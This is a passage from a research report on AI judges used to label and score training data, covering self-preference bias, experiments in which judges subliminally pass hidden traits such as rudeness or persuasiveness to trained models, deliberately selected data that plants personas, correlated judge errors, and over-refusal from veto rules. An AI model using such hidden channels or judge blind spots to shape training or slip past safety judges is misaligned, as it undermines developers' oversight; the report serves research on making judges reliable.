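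Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 judged responses from five models, including their own. The analysis covered 7,489 verdicts and adjusted for how strict each judge was and how often each model's responses failed. Judges were less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from a model in their own family. The coefficient was −0.350, meaning the odds of an "unacceptable" verdict were about 30% lower. If an outside judge had a 30% chance of rejecting a response, a judge from the same family would have about a 23% chance.

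The family effect is similar in size to the increase that Awuni and colleagues found for quality, although the two scales are not directly comparable. It did not substantially change how the models compared, because differences between models were much larger. The coefficient for a response from GPT-5.4 rather than Claude Opus 4.6 was 1.834, more than five times the family effect. The analysis pools all three judges, so it can't show whether one of them accounts for most of the leniency.

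A judge that rates its own responses leniently may not be favoring them. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, GPT-4o mini called almost all of its own regulated advice safe, but four judges from other developers also called almost all of that advice safe.

A judge's bias toward its own family may differ between safety labels and quality ratings. The bias might be weaker for safety labels because a short refusal contains little distinctive style for a judge to favor. But a developer usually trains its models under similar safety policies, so a judge may approve of the borderline answers that models from its own family learned to give. People can't easily settle which labels are right. When a second parent relabeled some of the *CAREBench* responses, they agreed with the first parent 78% of the time.

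During training, such leniency would probably matter most with pass-or-fail verdicts, because a lenient judge could give a borderline response the same reward as a clearly safe one.

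## Can a judge pass on traits that its labels never mention?

A judge can slightly shift a trained model's preferences by labeling text that has nothing to do with them. Two research groups showed this in 2026, using small models and meaningless strings of numbers or syllables. The shifts varied from trait to trait and rarely changed the model's answers. Both groups found these shifts when the judge and the trained model were copies of the same model. Only one group also tried other judges, and it detected no transfer from them.

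### Preferences hidden in numbers

Both experiments build on earlier work in which the trained model imitated another model's text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it write number sequences such as "285, 574, 384". They kept only the sequences that matched a strict format and trained a fresh copy of the same model to imitate them. The copy's preference for owls rose substantially, although its training data contained only numbers. Misalignment, meaning behavior that a model's developers would not want, spread in a similar way. A copy trained on a misaligned model's step-by-step reasoning became misaligned too, even though the researchers had kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. They call this effect subliminal learning.

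Subliminal learning depended on the two models having a shared starting point. A copy of GPT-4.1 nano picked up a preference when trained on numbers generated by another copy that had it, but Qwen2.5 did not. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o influenced each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved set of model weights. Cloud and colleagues also proved that when two models start from identical weights, one sufficiently small training step on anything the first model writes moves the second model toward the first.

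The effect is also fragile. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) tested four models by telling each one to love an animal and training a copy on the numbers it generated. Only one of the four showed a meaningful shift.

A judge that only supplies labels for DPO has a much narrower channel.

### One bit per pair

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether such labels are enough to pass on a trait. They used two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, one as the judge and one as the trained model. The trained model wrote five continuations of each list of numbers. The researchers told the judge that it loved cats, lions or pandas.

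The researchers measured how probable each continuation was for the judge, once with the animal instruction and once with a neutral one, rather than asking the judge which was best. They used the continuation that gained the most probability from the animal instruction as the chosen response and the one that gained the least as the rejected response.

A developer normally uses one judge's verdict alone, which mixes any hidden preference with everything else that affects the judge's choice. Subtracting the neutral judge removes what the two judges have in common and leaves mostly the hidden preference. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, this common part made up 96% to 99.6% of the judges' effect.

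For each animal, Magistrali and colleagues trained one model on the pairs as labeled ("normal") and another with every label reversed ("swapped"). They also trained a control model on pairs selected with the neutral instruction alone. If the labels carried the preference, the normal model should give the animal a higher probability than the control does, and the swapped model should give it a lower one. The table shows the shifts after DPO, calculated from the probabilities the models gave to five animals in multiple-choice questions.

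| Judge's animal | Normal compared with control | Swapped compared with control | Gap between normal and swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 |

All six shifts went in the expected direction, but those for pandas were tiny. On the same test, models trained to imitate an animal-loving model's numbers shifted by 6.52 for cats, 1.40 for lions and 4.64 for pandas. Labels alone had a larger effect than imitation for lions, a slightly smaller one for cats and almost none for pandas. The gaps in the last column look larger than the imitation results partly because each gap combines two shifts in opposite directions.

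Magistrali and colleagues suspect that pandas did worse because the judge had a weaker preference for them to begin with, but they did not test this. Some of the judge's effect may also have been on the student's preference for another animal. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a model's trait can shift a different trait in its student more than it shifts the same trait. The result could also be due to chance, since the published margins of error reflect only variation among the 50 test questions, not variation between training runs.

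The researchers also ran a second round, in which the newly trained models wrote the next set of continuations. They highlight that the effect can grow over rounds, as it did when the models imitated the chosen responses and the gaps rose from 1.22–2.26 to 1.92–3.72. But with DPO, which had the larger effect on cats and lions, all three gaps shrank, to 8.24 for cats, 9.58 for lions and 0.18 for pandas.

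In a further test, closer to ordinary labeling, the judge saw two continuations and chose the one that better reflected its "inner preferences". The normal model then preferred the animal more strongly than the swapped model did on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. If the labels had no effect, these figures would be about 50%, so the labels seemed to shift preferences in the wrong direction. Both the normal and swapped models also liked cats more than the control did on most questions. Using a judge that had already learned to love the animal, and also had the animal instruction, raised the figures to 84% for lions and 62% for pandas, but only 2% for cats.

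### Live scores from a judge with a favorite animal

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* removes the artificial subtraction. Two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, wrote lists of numbers or invented words. The judge, a copy of the same model but with a favorite animal, scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. GRPO standardized these scores within groups of eight lists and used them to train the model that wrote the lists for 80 steps. The researchers penalized any list that contained the animals' names.

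The researchers paired each training run with another that started from the same weights and used the same prompts, but had a judge with a different favorite animal. They needed this comparison because training also shifted the models' animal preferences for other reasons. Those shifts, which were common to both runs in a pair, varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the shift the researchers were looking for.

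The researchers tested all 48 combinations of two models, two kinds of text, six pairs of animals and two ways of giving the judge its preference (instructions or extra training). They excluded two combinations because the model wrote too few valid lists at the start. In 17 of the other 46, the trained model moved toward its judge's animal and the result met a 5% false-discovery threshold, which limits the expected share of false positives among the positive results. An eighteenth narrowly missed the threshold, at 5.6%. In six of the 17, the text contained only numbers.

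The shifts were small. On average across the 18 combinations, the ratio of the two animal names' probabilities differed between twins by a factor of about 1.07. If one twin were equally likely to complete a sentence with "elephant" or "tiger", the other would complete it with "elephant" about 52% of the time.

Even that difference rarely appeared in the models' answers. The researchers sampled answers in 12 combinations and found a shift toward the judge's animal in two. The shifts, measured as half the difference between twins, were 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points, and neither remained significant after correction for the 12 tests. In a third combination, answers shifted 0.6 points away from the judge's animal.

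### Four stages between the judge and the answer

The researchers divide the process into four stages, any of which can fail.

| Stage | What has to happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emission | The judge's favorite animal affects how it scores the lists | Found in 45 of 46 combinations |
| Absorption | Learning to write the favored lists also moves the model toward that animal | Strong in some combinations, near zero or reversed in others |
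| Transfer | The small pushes add up as the model's writing changes | 17 of 46, plus one borderline case |
| Behavior | The shift reaches the words the model uses in its answers | Two of 12, before correction |

Emission has an ordinary explanation. Judges tended to favor invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. For numbers, the animal's name in the instructions made a judge favor larger or smaller values, regardless of the animal's real size.

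Much of what transferred was an association with the animal's name rather than a liking for the animal. In six combinations, the researchers changed only the judge's instructions. A judge told to love the animal moved the model toward it in five of them. A judge told to hate the animal still moved the model toward it in three, and a judge told only that it had read about the animal did so in two. When the instructions named both animals and changed only which one the judge liked, the effect on the judge's scores fell to a fifth or less of its original size.

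Absorption explains why emission, though nearly universal, so often failed to pass on a trait. A judge that loves sloths might favor certain lists, but training on its labels moves the model toward sloths only if making those lists more probable also makes the word "sloth" more probable. Whether it does depends on the trained model's weights, so it can change during training.

Training can also shift a model without changing its answers. In one combination with strong transfer, the answers stayed the same because training had not affected the capitalized singular form of the name, which the model used when answering directly.

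To check that the judge's preference caused the transfer, the researchers had both judges score every list, then trained both twins on the average of the two scores. This removed only the difference between the judges' scores. In the two combinations tested, the shift fell from 0.073 to −0.034 and from 0.089 to 0.004, on a scale where 0.035 corresponds to the factor of 1.07. Neither remaining value was distinguishable from zero. Training still changed the models about as much overall as before, so the whole effect had come from a few percent of the variation in rewards.

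Replacing the scores with ranks made no detectable difference. The preference was in the ranking of the responses, so rounding off small score differences might not remove it unless the rounding also creates ties.

### Judges built on another model

The most important result for choosing a judge is that the researchers detected no transfer of the preference in any of the 46 combinations when they repeated them with Qwen judging Llama and Llama judging Qwen. The average shift was 0.002, compared with 0.016 when the judge was a copy of the trained model. The judges' scores still reflected their favorite animals in 45 of the combinations, and training still changed the models substantially.

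Smaller samples could explain some of the missing results. The comparison used eight pairs of twins per combination, while every positive result in the main experiment came from at least 16. The effect was still weaker with the other family's judge when the researchers compared the same combinations and random seeds. This difference was clear when they gave more weight to the more precise results, but only borderline when they weighted all combinations equally.

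Belonging to the same model family was not enough for transfer. The researchers also took eight combinations that had shown transfer and replaced the judge with Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B. None of the 16 new pairings produced a detectable effect, including those within the same family. On the same seeds, the average shift fell from 0.041 to −0.007 with the larger judge from the same family and to 0.012 with the one from the other family.

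Different models express the same preference through different lists. The researchers measured how the animal changed each judge's scores for the same lists, and the correlation between the changes for the trained model's own judge and those for any other judge was at most 0.12. The other judges still influenced the model, but in ways mostly unrelated to the animal.

Subliminal transfer thus seems to depend more on shared weights than on brand, which also fits Cloud and colleagues' result for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Self-preference doesn't require shared weights, because a judge can favor the familiar style of a related model of a different size. A Qwen3 judge used to train a Qwen2.5 model, as in *QUBRIC*, might therefore show self-preference without passing on hidden traits. The risk of subliminal transfer should be higher when a model judges its own responses, or when a company uses one model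 to train another that started from the same checkpoint. None of the five assistant recipes described earlier is reported to use a copy of the trained model as its judge.

However, deliberately selected training data can pass on traits to models from different families. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) picked subsets of ordinary preference data that gave models a new persona or made them respond in a language absent from the data. The same subsets worked on models from different families. They attribute the effect to slight statistical connections between almost any example and almost any trait, which add up when many point in the same direction.

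That differs from a judge labeling every pair for quality, because someone chose the examples to produce the trait. But it means that using a judge from another family would not protect a developer against manipulated preference data. Such manipulation may be detectable, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a way to recover the hidden instruction from the selected pairs.

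### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

A preference for sloths is harmless, so *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* also tests traits that a developer would want to keep out of a model. The researchers told one judge that it loved being rude, harsh or persuasive, and its counterpart that it loved being polite, gentle or neutral. During training, the models still wrote only numbers or invented words. Afterward, the researchers measured how the models described their own manner.

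The table shows the shift at the end of training, divided by its standard deviation across 40 pairs of twins. Positive values are shifts toward the judge's trait, and bold marks statistically significant results.

| Judge's trait | Llama, syllables | Llama, numbers | Qwen, syllables | Qwen, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude | −0.06 | −0.01 | 0.20 | **−0.57** |
| Harsh | 0.07 | 0.10 | **0.95** | **0.62** |
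| Persuasive | 0.10 | **0.51** | **0.42** | **−0.41** |

Six of the 12 combinations shifted significantly, four toward the judge's trait and two away from it. The direction could change during training. When Qwen wrote numbers for the persuasive judge, the model first moved toward persuasiveness and later away from it. These values measure how consistent the shifts were across twins, not how much ruder or harsher a user would find the model.

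The effect on answers was again small. The researchers used answer probabilities to infer which description of itself the model would choose. These choices moved toward the judge's trait in three combinations, all with Qwen, by at most one percentage point. In one of the three, the shift in the table was in the opposite direction.

Measuring absorption before training helped predict how each run would begin. The three combinations with the weakest alignment between judge and model showed no transfer, and the other nine started in the predicted direction. But by the last step, the correlation between absorption and transfer was only 0.14. For 57% of combinations in the animal experiments, a rule based on absorption correctly predicted whether transfer would be established. Always predicting "no transfer" would have been correct for 61%.

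### How far this is from ordinary training

Hidden preferences were unusually easy to pass on in these experiments because the judges had one exaggerated preference and the text contained nothing useful to assess. In ordinary training, responses also differ in accuracy, clarity and safety, and these differences would probably outweigh a preference for certain letters or numbers.

The judges in the main experiments also scored text by its probability, while most judges used in training answer a question about its quality. A probability score closely tracks how the judge would write. When the judge was a copy of the trained model, the part of the score common to both twins had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the trained model's own probabilities. A verdict on whether a response is helpful or safe may transmit much less, and Magistrali and colleagues' weak results with explicit choices are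 consistent with this.

Nobody has shown the effect in the large models that companies deploy. The trained models had between 1 and 7 billion parameters, and most of the reinforcement learning runs lasted only 80 steps. Longer training would not necessarily strengthen the effect. When the researchers extended one combination to 160 steps, the shift peaked at 0.100 near step 48 and fell to 0.018 by the end.

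Ordinary judges have values that nobody gave them on purpose. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while a Llama-based one preferred "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

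Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical data. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training but remained after 77,000 preference pairs. It closed after roughly 100,000 pairs, but a similar gap between Qwen and the other two families remained. The researchers did not train language models on these scores, so the experiment shows that judges have such leanings but not whether trained models acquire them.

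If a trained model did acquire a judge's traits, it would usually do so by a more direct route than a subliminal one. A judge that favors harsh answers can reward them whenever the prompts allow them. The subliminal route matters most when a developer uses a judge only on mathematics or code and assumes that its other preferences can't affect the model.

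## Does a panel of judges remove the dependence on any one?

A panel can cancel the quirks of individual judges, but not the errors its members share, and language models share many. Some developers already use panels to label training data. Skywork AI, for example, merged the labels of several judges to limit the influence of each.

### How correlation weakens a vote

Suppose five judges each label 80% of responses correctly, and their errors are independent. A majority vote will be correct on about 94% of responses, which is more accurate than any single judge. If all five judges err on the same responses, the vote is correct on only 80%, the same as one judge alone.

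Real panels fall between these extremes. A formula from survey statistics converts n judges with correlated errors into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between any two judges' errors, and v is the variance of each judge's error. The average of n independent errors has variance v / n. When the errors correlate, the variance rises to v × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average error would have that same variance.

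Five judges whose errors correlate at 0.6 count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5 independent judges. Adding more such judges barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7.

The formula assumes that all judges make errors of similar size, that every pair has the same correlation, and that the developer takes a plain average. It is only a guide for a majority vote. It also leaves out any constant error across responses. If every judge scores every response one point too harshly, the panel's average is also one point too harsh, however many judges it has.

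### Nine judges worth about two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine judges from seven model families. On three datasets, the judges answered questions about how short texts relate, such as whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labeled each item, and a judge's answer counted as wrong if it differed from their most common label. On the fourth, RewardBench, the judges decided which of two responses was better.

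| Dataset | Effective number of judges | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.39. A second method, which does not assume equal correlations, gave almost the same effective number of independent judges (2.16). Weighting judges by their accuracy, or estimating each one's typical mistakes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and the performance predicted for independent judges.

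The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because a developer needs correct labels to know which judge is best. The average judge was right on 67.5% of the MNLI items, 4.5 points below the panel.

Choosing judges from different developers did not make their errors independent. Errors correlated only slightly more within model families than between them, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the effective number of judges to 1.93.

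*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern among 71 models answering multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers, so replacing weak judges with strong ones may make a panel more accurate but less diverse.

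*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even higher average correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. By the formula, those three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters.

### Agreement with each other and with people

The judges in those tasks did not rate open-ended answers, which have no single correct label. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, studied such ratings in eight Indian languages. They tested 42 judges: 15 models and 27 versions of them that the researchers had trained further or given examples. In one part of the study, five judges and three people rated 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters' scores.

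| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations (made-up content) | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two criteria, the AI judges agreed with each other about as often as people agreed with each other, but they agreed with people much less often. The judges seem to have shared a standard that people did not. The gap was smaller for task quality, which depends on requirements that a rater can verify.

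Adding judges to a panel brought its judgments closer to people's, but the gains leveled off. Mukherjee and colleagues report the results as angles, converted here to correlations. For acceptable language, the correlation with the average of two people was about 0.25 for one judge and 0.38 for all five. By extrapolation, an unlimited number of similar judges would reach about 0.40, still below a third person's 0.43. For hallucinations, the shortfall was only about 0.01. For task quality, two judges were enough to exceed the third person's correlation.

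In a separate set of 2,430 pairs of answers to health questions, agreement (kappa) was 0.445 between judges and 0.128 between judges and people. The researchers' examples of such disagreements concern access to care, affordability, unnecessary treatment and emotional tone. The gap varied by language and almost disappeared in Telugu. The study did not cover safety labels.

### Safety verdicts on unfamiliar responses

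*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests four specialized safety models as judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, against 6,642 human labels. The responses came from four open models, many of them during attempts to get past the models' safeguards, so they often differed from the text developers usually use to validate judges.

On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Their accuracy depended on which model had written the response. For plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses and 58% of those from a much larger Gemma model.

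Combining the judges did not help. Their average score showed no clear relationship with the human ratings, and on some kinds of requests the judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. Judges with an overall accuracy of 51% to 59% were right only 17% to 30% of the time on responses that all the other judges had mislabeled. If the judges' errors were independent, their accuracy on these responses would have been about the same as their overall accuracy.

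These figures overstate how often judges fail on ordinary data. People labeled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, and they considered 78% of those harmless. This selection removed most of the easy refusals and kept many responses that tend to fool judges. The labelers also counted a response as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. A judge could reasonably apply a different standard. Large general-purpose judges might also do better.

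A panel can help when its members err in opposite directions. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, added an apology to the start of a response, left the rest unchanged, and asked 11 judges which version was safer. GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the version with the apology, while Cohere's Command R tended to choose the one without it. Panels selected with such biases in mind agreed more closely with people and were harder to mislead, but an apology or similar wording still swayed the best of them. Most of the 11 judges favored the apology, so a panel chosen at random would probably favor it too.

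### Five ways to settle a disagreement

When judges on a panel disagree, the voting rule determines what the model learns. For example, two judges might give a safety rating of 5 out of 5 to the response that refuses to help hack a neighbor's wifi but explains how home networks get compromised, while a third gives it a 1.

| Rule | Result | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Safe | Treats the response like a plain refusal |
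| Average | 3.7 out of 5 | Ranks it between a plain refusal and hacking instructions |
| Veto by any judge | Unsafe | Treats it like hacking instructions |
| Escalation | A stronger judge decides | Follows that judge's standard |
| Dropping | No label | Teaches the model nothing about this response |

A majority vote can overrule the one judge that is right. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), panels of three judges checked factual claims, some of which had conflicting evidence. In almost half of the cases where a panel wrongly settled on one side, one judge had identified the conflict but was outvoted. When any one judge could block a verdict, panels recognized 89% of the conflicts, but their accuracy on claims with clear evidence fell from 78% to 67%. In safety training, the equivalent drawback would be more over-refusal.

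A veto can also require several votes. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 judges check feedback on students' programs. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever four judges objected caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. But the researchers needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

Averaging preserves some of the doubt, but it gives more influence to judges that use the whole scale. A judge whose scores range from 1 to 5 moves the average more than one that gives only 4s and 5s. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept the disagreement as a label in *SafeAtlas-VL*. They combined the verdicts of three guard classifiers into five levels, from unanimously safe to unanimously unsafe, and trained a new classifier to predict the level.

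Escalation means paying for another judge only when the panel disagrees. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) describes sending every two-to-one split on a Chinese safety benchmark to Claude Opus 4.8 and having people inspect 40% of those cases. If training labels were produced this way, the borderline cases would again depend on one judge, and those are the cases where the choice of judge matters most.

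Dropping disputed items can remove a large part of the data. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) collected labels from seven safety judges to train small classifiers. Keeping only responses that no judge called harmful, or that at least five did, removed 45% of the 563,000 examples. Agreement (kappa) rose from 0.23 to 0.81, but mainly because the hard cases were gone. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a filter that also discards examples labeled unsafe in the original data if the judges don't recognize them as unsafe, so a classifier trained on the remaining data never learns from those examples.

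Low agreement does not guarantee a diverse panel either. Two of Jeon and colleagues' judges were the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with different instructions, and the agreement between them (kappa) was only 0.03. Two others, based on GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.67. Much of the disagreement therefore probably came from different definitions of harm, and a vote among such judges combines answers to different questions.

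Asking one judge repeatedly does not replace a panel, because taking the majority of its votes makes its usual answer even more likely, whether that answer is right or wrong. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), gpt-oss-120b usually gave the wrong verdict on about a fifth of the criteria. On those criteria, a single vote was right 10.5% of the time, while a majority of five votes was right only 4.4% of the time.

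### Panels that score during training

Most research on panels concerns evaluation, but Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used pairs of judges to provide the reward during GRPO training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with written criteria and tested it on HealthBench.

| Judge or panel | Rule | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 0.257 |
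| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini | | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Average, dropping disputed responses | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | Average, dropping disputed responses | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | Weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | Weighted by confidence, dropping disputed responses | 0.364 |

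The researchers dropped a response when the judges' ratings differed by more than about 1.2 points on a five-point scale, which removed roughly 5% of responses for the Gemini and DeepSeek pair. They did this by replacing the response's reward with the average reward of the other responses in its group, so that training neither raised nor lowered its probability.

The confidence weights came from the probabilities that each judge gave to the five possible ratings. A judge that puts all its probability on 4 gets a weight of 1. A judge that splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4 has an average rating of 3 and a weight of 0.5. The combined rating for these two judges is 3.67, compared with 3.5 for a plain average.

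The best panel beat every judge used alone, but the evidence is weak. In a test on 1,000 of the HealthBench prompts, dropping 5% of responses raised the Gemini and DeepSeek pair's score from 0.314 to 0.330, while dropping 2% lowered it to 0.273 and dropping 14% lowered it to 0.251. This irregular pattern suggests that scores vary a lot by chance between training runs. The researchers also chose the cutoff using prompts that counted toward the final score. On a science test, where they trained each version five times, the best panel scored 41.2% and the best single judge 40.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

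They did not test safety training, and they warn that dropping disputed responses could remove cases where one judge flags a safety problem that the others miss.

### What people add, and where they disagree

People can catch errors that models share. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for the nine models. But human review is slow. Jain and colleagues needed about 200 hours to label feedback from five models on 366 short programs.

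Reviewing only disputed items saves some of that time. In Kohli's main dataset, the nine judges disagreed on 681 of 1,000 items, and those items contained about 90% of the panel's errors. But the panel was also wrong on 9.1% of its unanimous verdicts, so a developer still needs people to check a random sample of them.

More reviewers may not produce a clear answer on borderline harm. Wang and colleagues asked people which of two examples was riskier. When the examples were one level apart on the five-level scale, people chose the higher-level one 61.8% of the time, called it a tie 22.4%, and chose the other 15.8%. Additional reviewers would show more precisely how opinion divides, but someone would still have to decide which view the model should learn. The reviewers in *Who Judges the Judges?* labeled responses separately, then consulted the written policy as they discussed unresolved disagreements.

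### When a panel is worth its cost

Using a panel still involves choosing judges. For the safety dataset *Aegis2.0* (2025), researchers chose three models and their prompts by how closely the resulting labels matched WildGuard's, so a fourth judge influenced every vote. The voting rule can matter more than the panel's members. When Liu and colleagues changed only the rule for a panel of DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, the HealthBench score moved from 0.295 to 0.364, a wider range than across the five judges they tested singly.

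A panel is most useful when a developer can't tell which judge is best, because it protects against picking a poor one. It also helps when the judges have known biases in opposite directions, or when the developer will use their disagreements to decide which cases people should review. A small panel provides most of the benefit. At the correlation that Kohli measured, three judges count as 1.7 independent ones and nine count as 2.2.

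The cost of running a panel matters less for stored preference pairs, which the panel labels once, than for live scoring, where every judge must score every new response. A developer with enough human labels to compare the judges may do better to use only the best one. In Kohli's tests, the best judge roughly matched or beat the full panel with a ninth of the verdicts.

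## What should developers test and report about their judge?

A developer can find out cheaply how much a dataset depends on the judge that labeled it. The developer draws a random sample of preference pairs, has a judge from another model family label them under the same instructions, and counts the labels that change. If 60 of 500 labels change, the flip rate is 12%. The sample covers only part of the data, so the rate for the whole dataset could be somewhat different. Its 95% interval is

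0.12 ± 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 500)

or about 9% to 15%. Halving that margin takes four times as many pairs. At less than one cent per AI label, relabeling 500 pairs costs under $5.

### Which changes come from the new judge?

Some of the 60 labels might have changed even with the old judge. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, repeatedly ran the judge in a safety-evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool did not set a temperature, so the judge ran at the provider's default of 1.0, and verdicts on some borderline items disagreed in up to about half of 20 runs. Setting the temperature to zero helped, but one or two of seven borderline items still got different verdicts.

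The developer should run the old judge a second time on the same pairs. If it changes 20 of its 500 labels, and the new judge is about as inconsistent, roughly a third of the 60 differences between the two judges are noise.

A judge that always picks the first response is perfectly consistent but useless, so *Reliability without Validity* (2026) recommends measuring consistency and bias together. In this test, developers can do that by showing both judges each pair in both orders. The paper also recommends correcting agreement for chance, because raw agreement overstated judges' ability to discriminate by tens of percentage points. When the two responses appear in random order, chance agreement is 50%, so a flip rate of 12% corresponds to a kappa of 0.76.

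Both judges also need to see the same material. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what three judges saw on seven benchmarks. What a judge saw mattered more than which judge was used, even though the judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. On instruction following and question answering, answers got worse when a system revised them using feedback from a judge that had not seen the material they had to conform to. If a developer gives the old judge the full safety policy and the new one a summary, the test mixes the effect of the summary with the effect of changing judges.

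### Changes by harm category

A random sample may contain hardly any safety data. Safety pairs made up 0.8% of LLM-jp-4's preference data, so 500 random pairs would include about four. A developer who wants to know about safety labels has to sample each harm category separately. Drawing the pairs before any filtering also helps, because a filtered sample contains only pairs on which the old judge had a clear preference and can't show which pairs the new judge would add.

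Suppose the 500 pairs all come from safety prompts, and the 60 changes are distributed as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Category | Pairs | Labels changed | Flip rate | 95% interval | Changes favoring the more cautious response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 150 | 6 | 4% | 2% to 8% | 3 |
| Cybercrime | 120 | 12 | 10% | 6% to 17% | 7 |
| Self-harm | 90 | 9 | 10% | 5% to 18% | 5 |
| Regulated advice | 80 | 28 | 35% | 25% to 46% | 26 |
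| Copyright | 60 | 5 | 8% | 4% to 18% | 2 |

The most important result, which the overall rate of 12% doesn't show, is that 26 of the 28 changes on regulated advice favor the more cautious response. A model trained on the new labels would probably refuse more of these requests. In the other four categories, 17 of the 32 changes favor the more cautious response and 15 favor the less cautious one, so much of their effect would cancel out. The intervals are wide in the smaller categories, and a developer worried about copyright would need more than 60 pairs.

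People should then review the 60 disputed pairs without seeing either judge's label. In *QUBRIC*, annotators saw the judges' labels and reasoning, which the researchers warn may have influenced the annotators. Their review still shows why developers should count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. Out of 100 verdicts, *QUBRIC* reports that DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly accepted 25 and wrongly rejected none, while Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly accepted 1 and wrongly rejected 13.

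If reviewers usually side with one judge, the developer knows which labels to trust. If they split evenly, the written policy probably doesn't settle these cases, and someone has to decide what it should require. Reviewers also need to check some of the 440 pairs whose labels did not change, because two judges can make the same mistake.

People should check the final label that enters training, because a developer may average several scores, apply a cutoff and drop ties before a pair gets that label. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) points out that most of an evaluation judge's individual decisions could be correct while the way they are combined is not. In that study, four people and two AI models rated the final labels, and the paper reports the judge's agreement with the people, with the AI models and with all six raters together. If it reported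 only the combined figure, high agreement with the AI raters could hide low agreement with people.

The results of this test also go out of date as the trained model improves. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained three models as judges on answers from older models, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of competition-style math problems on a single attempt. With all three training methods they tried, the judges were less accurate on answers from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. Training the judges on the newer models' answers improved their accuracy. General-purpose judges might hold up better, but a developer should still repeat the relabeling with responses from the latest version of the trained model.

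### Does the trained model change too?

Relabeling shows how many labels depend on the judge, but not how the trained model will behave. To find out, a developer can train several small models with each judge, changing only the random seed between runs with the same judge. Both judges, a third judge from another family, and a group of people then score all the models.

The next table shows four invented outcomes. Each number is the percentage of responses to borderline requests that a rater considers acceptable, averaged over five seeds.

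| Invented outcome | Training judge | Rated by judge A | Rated by judge B | Rated by judge C | Rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
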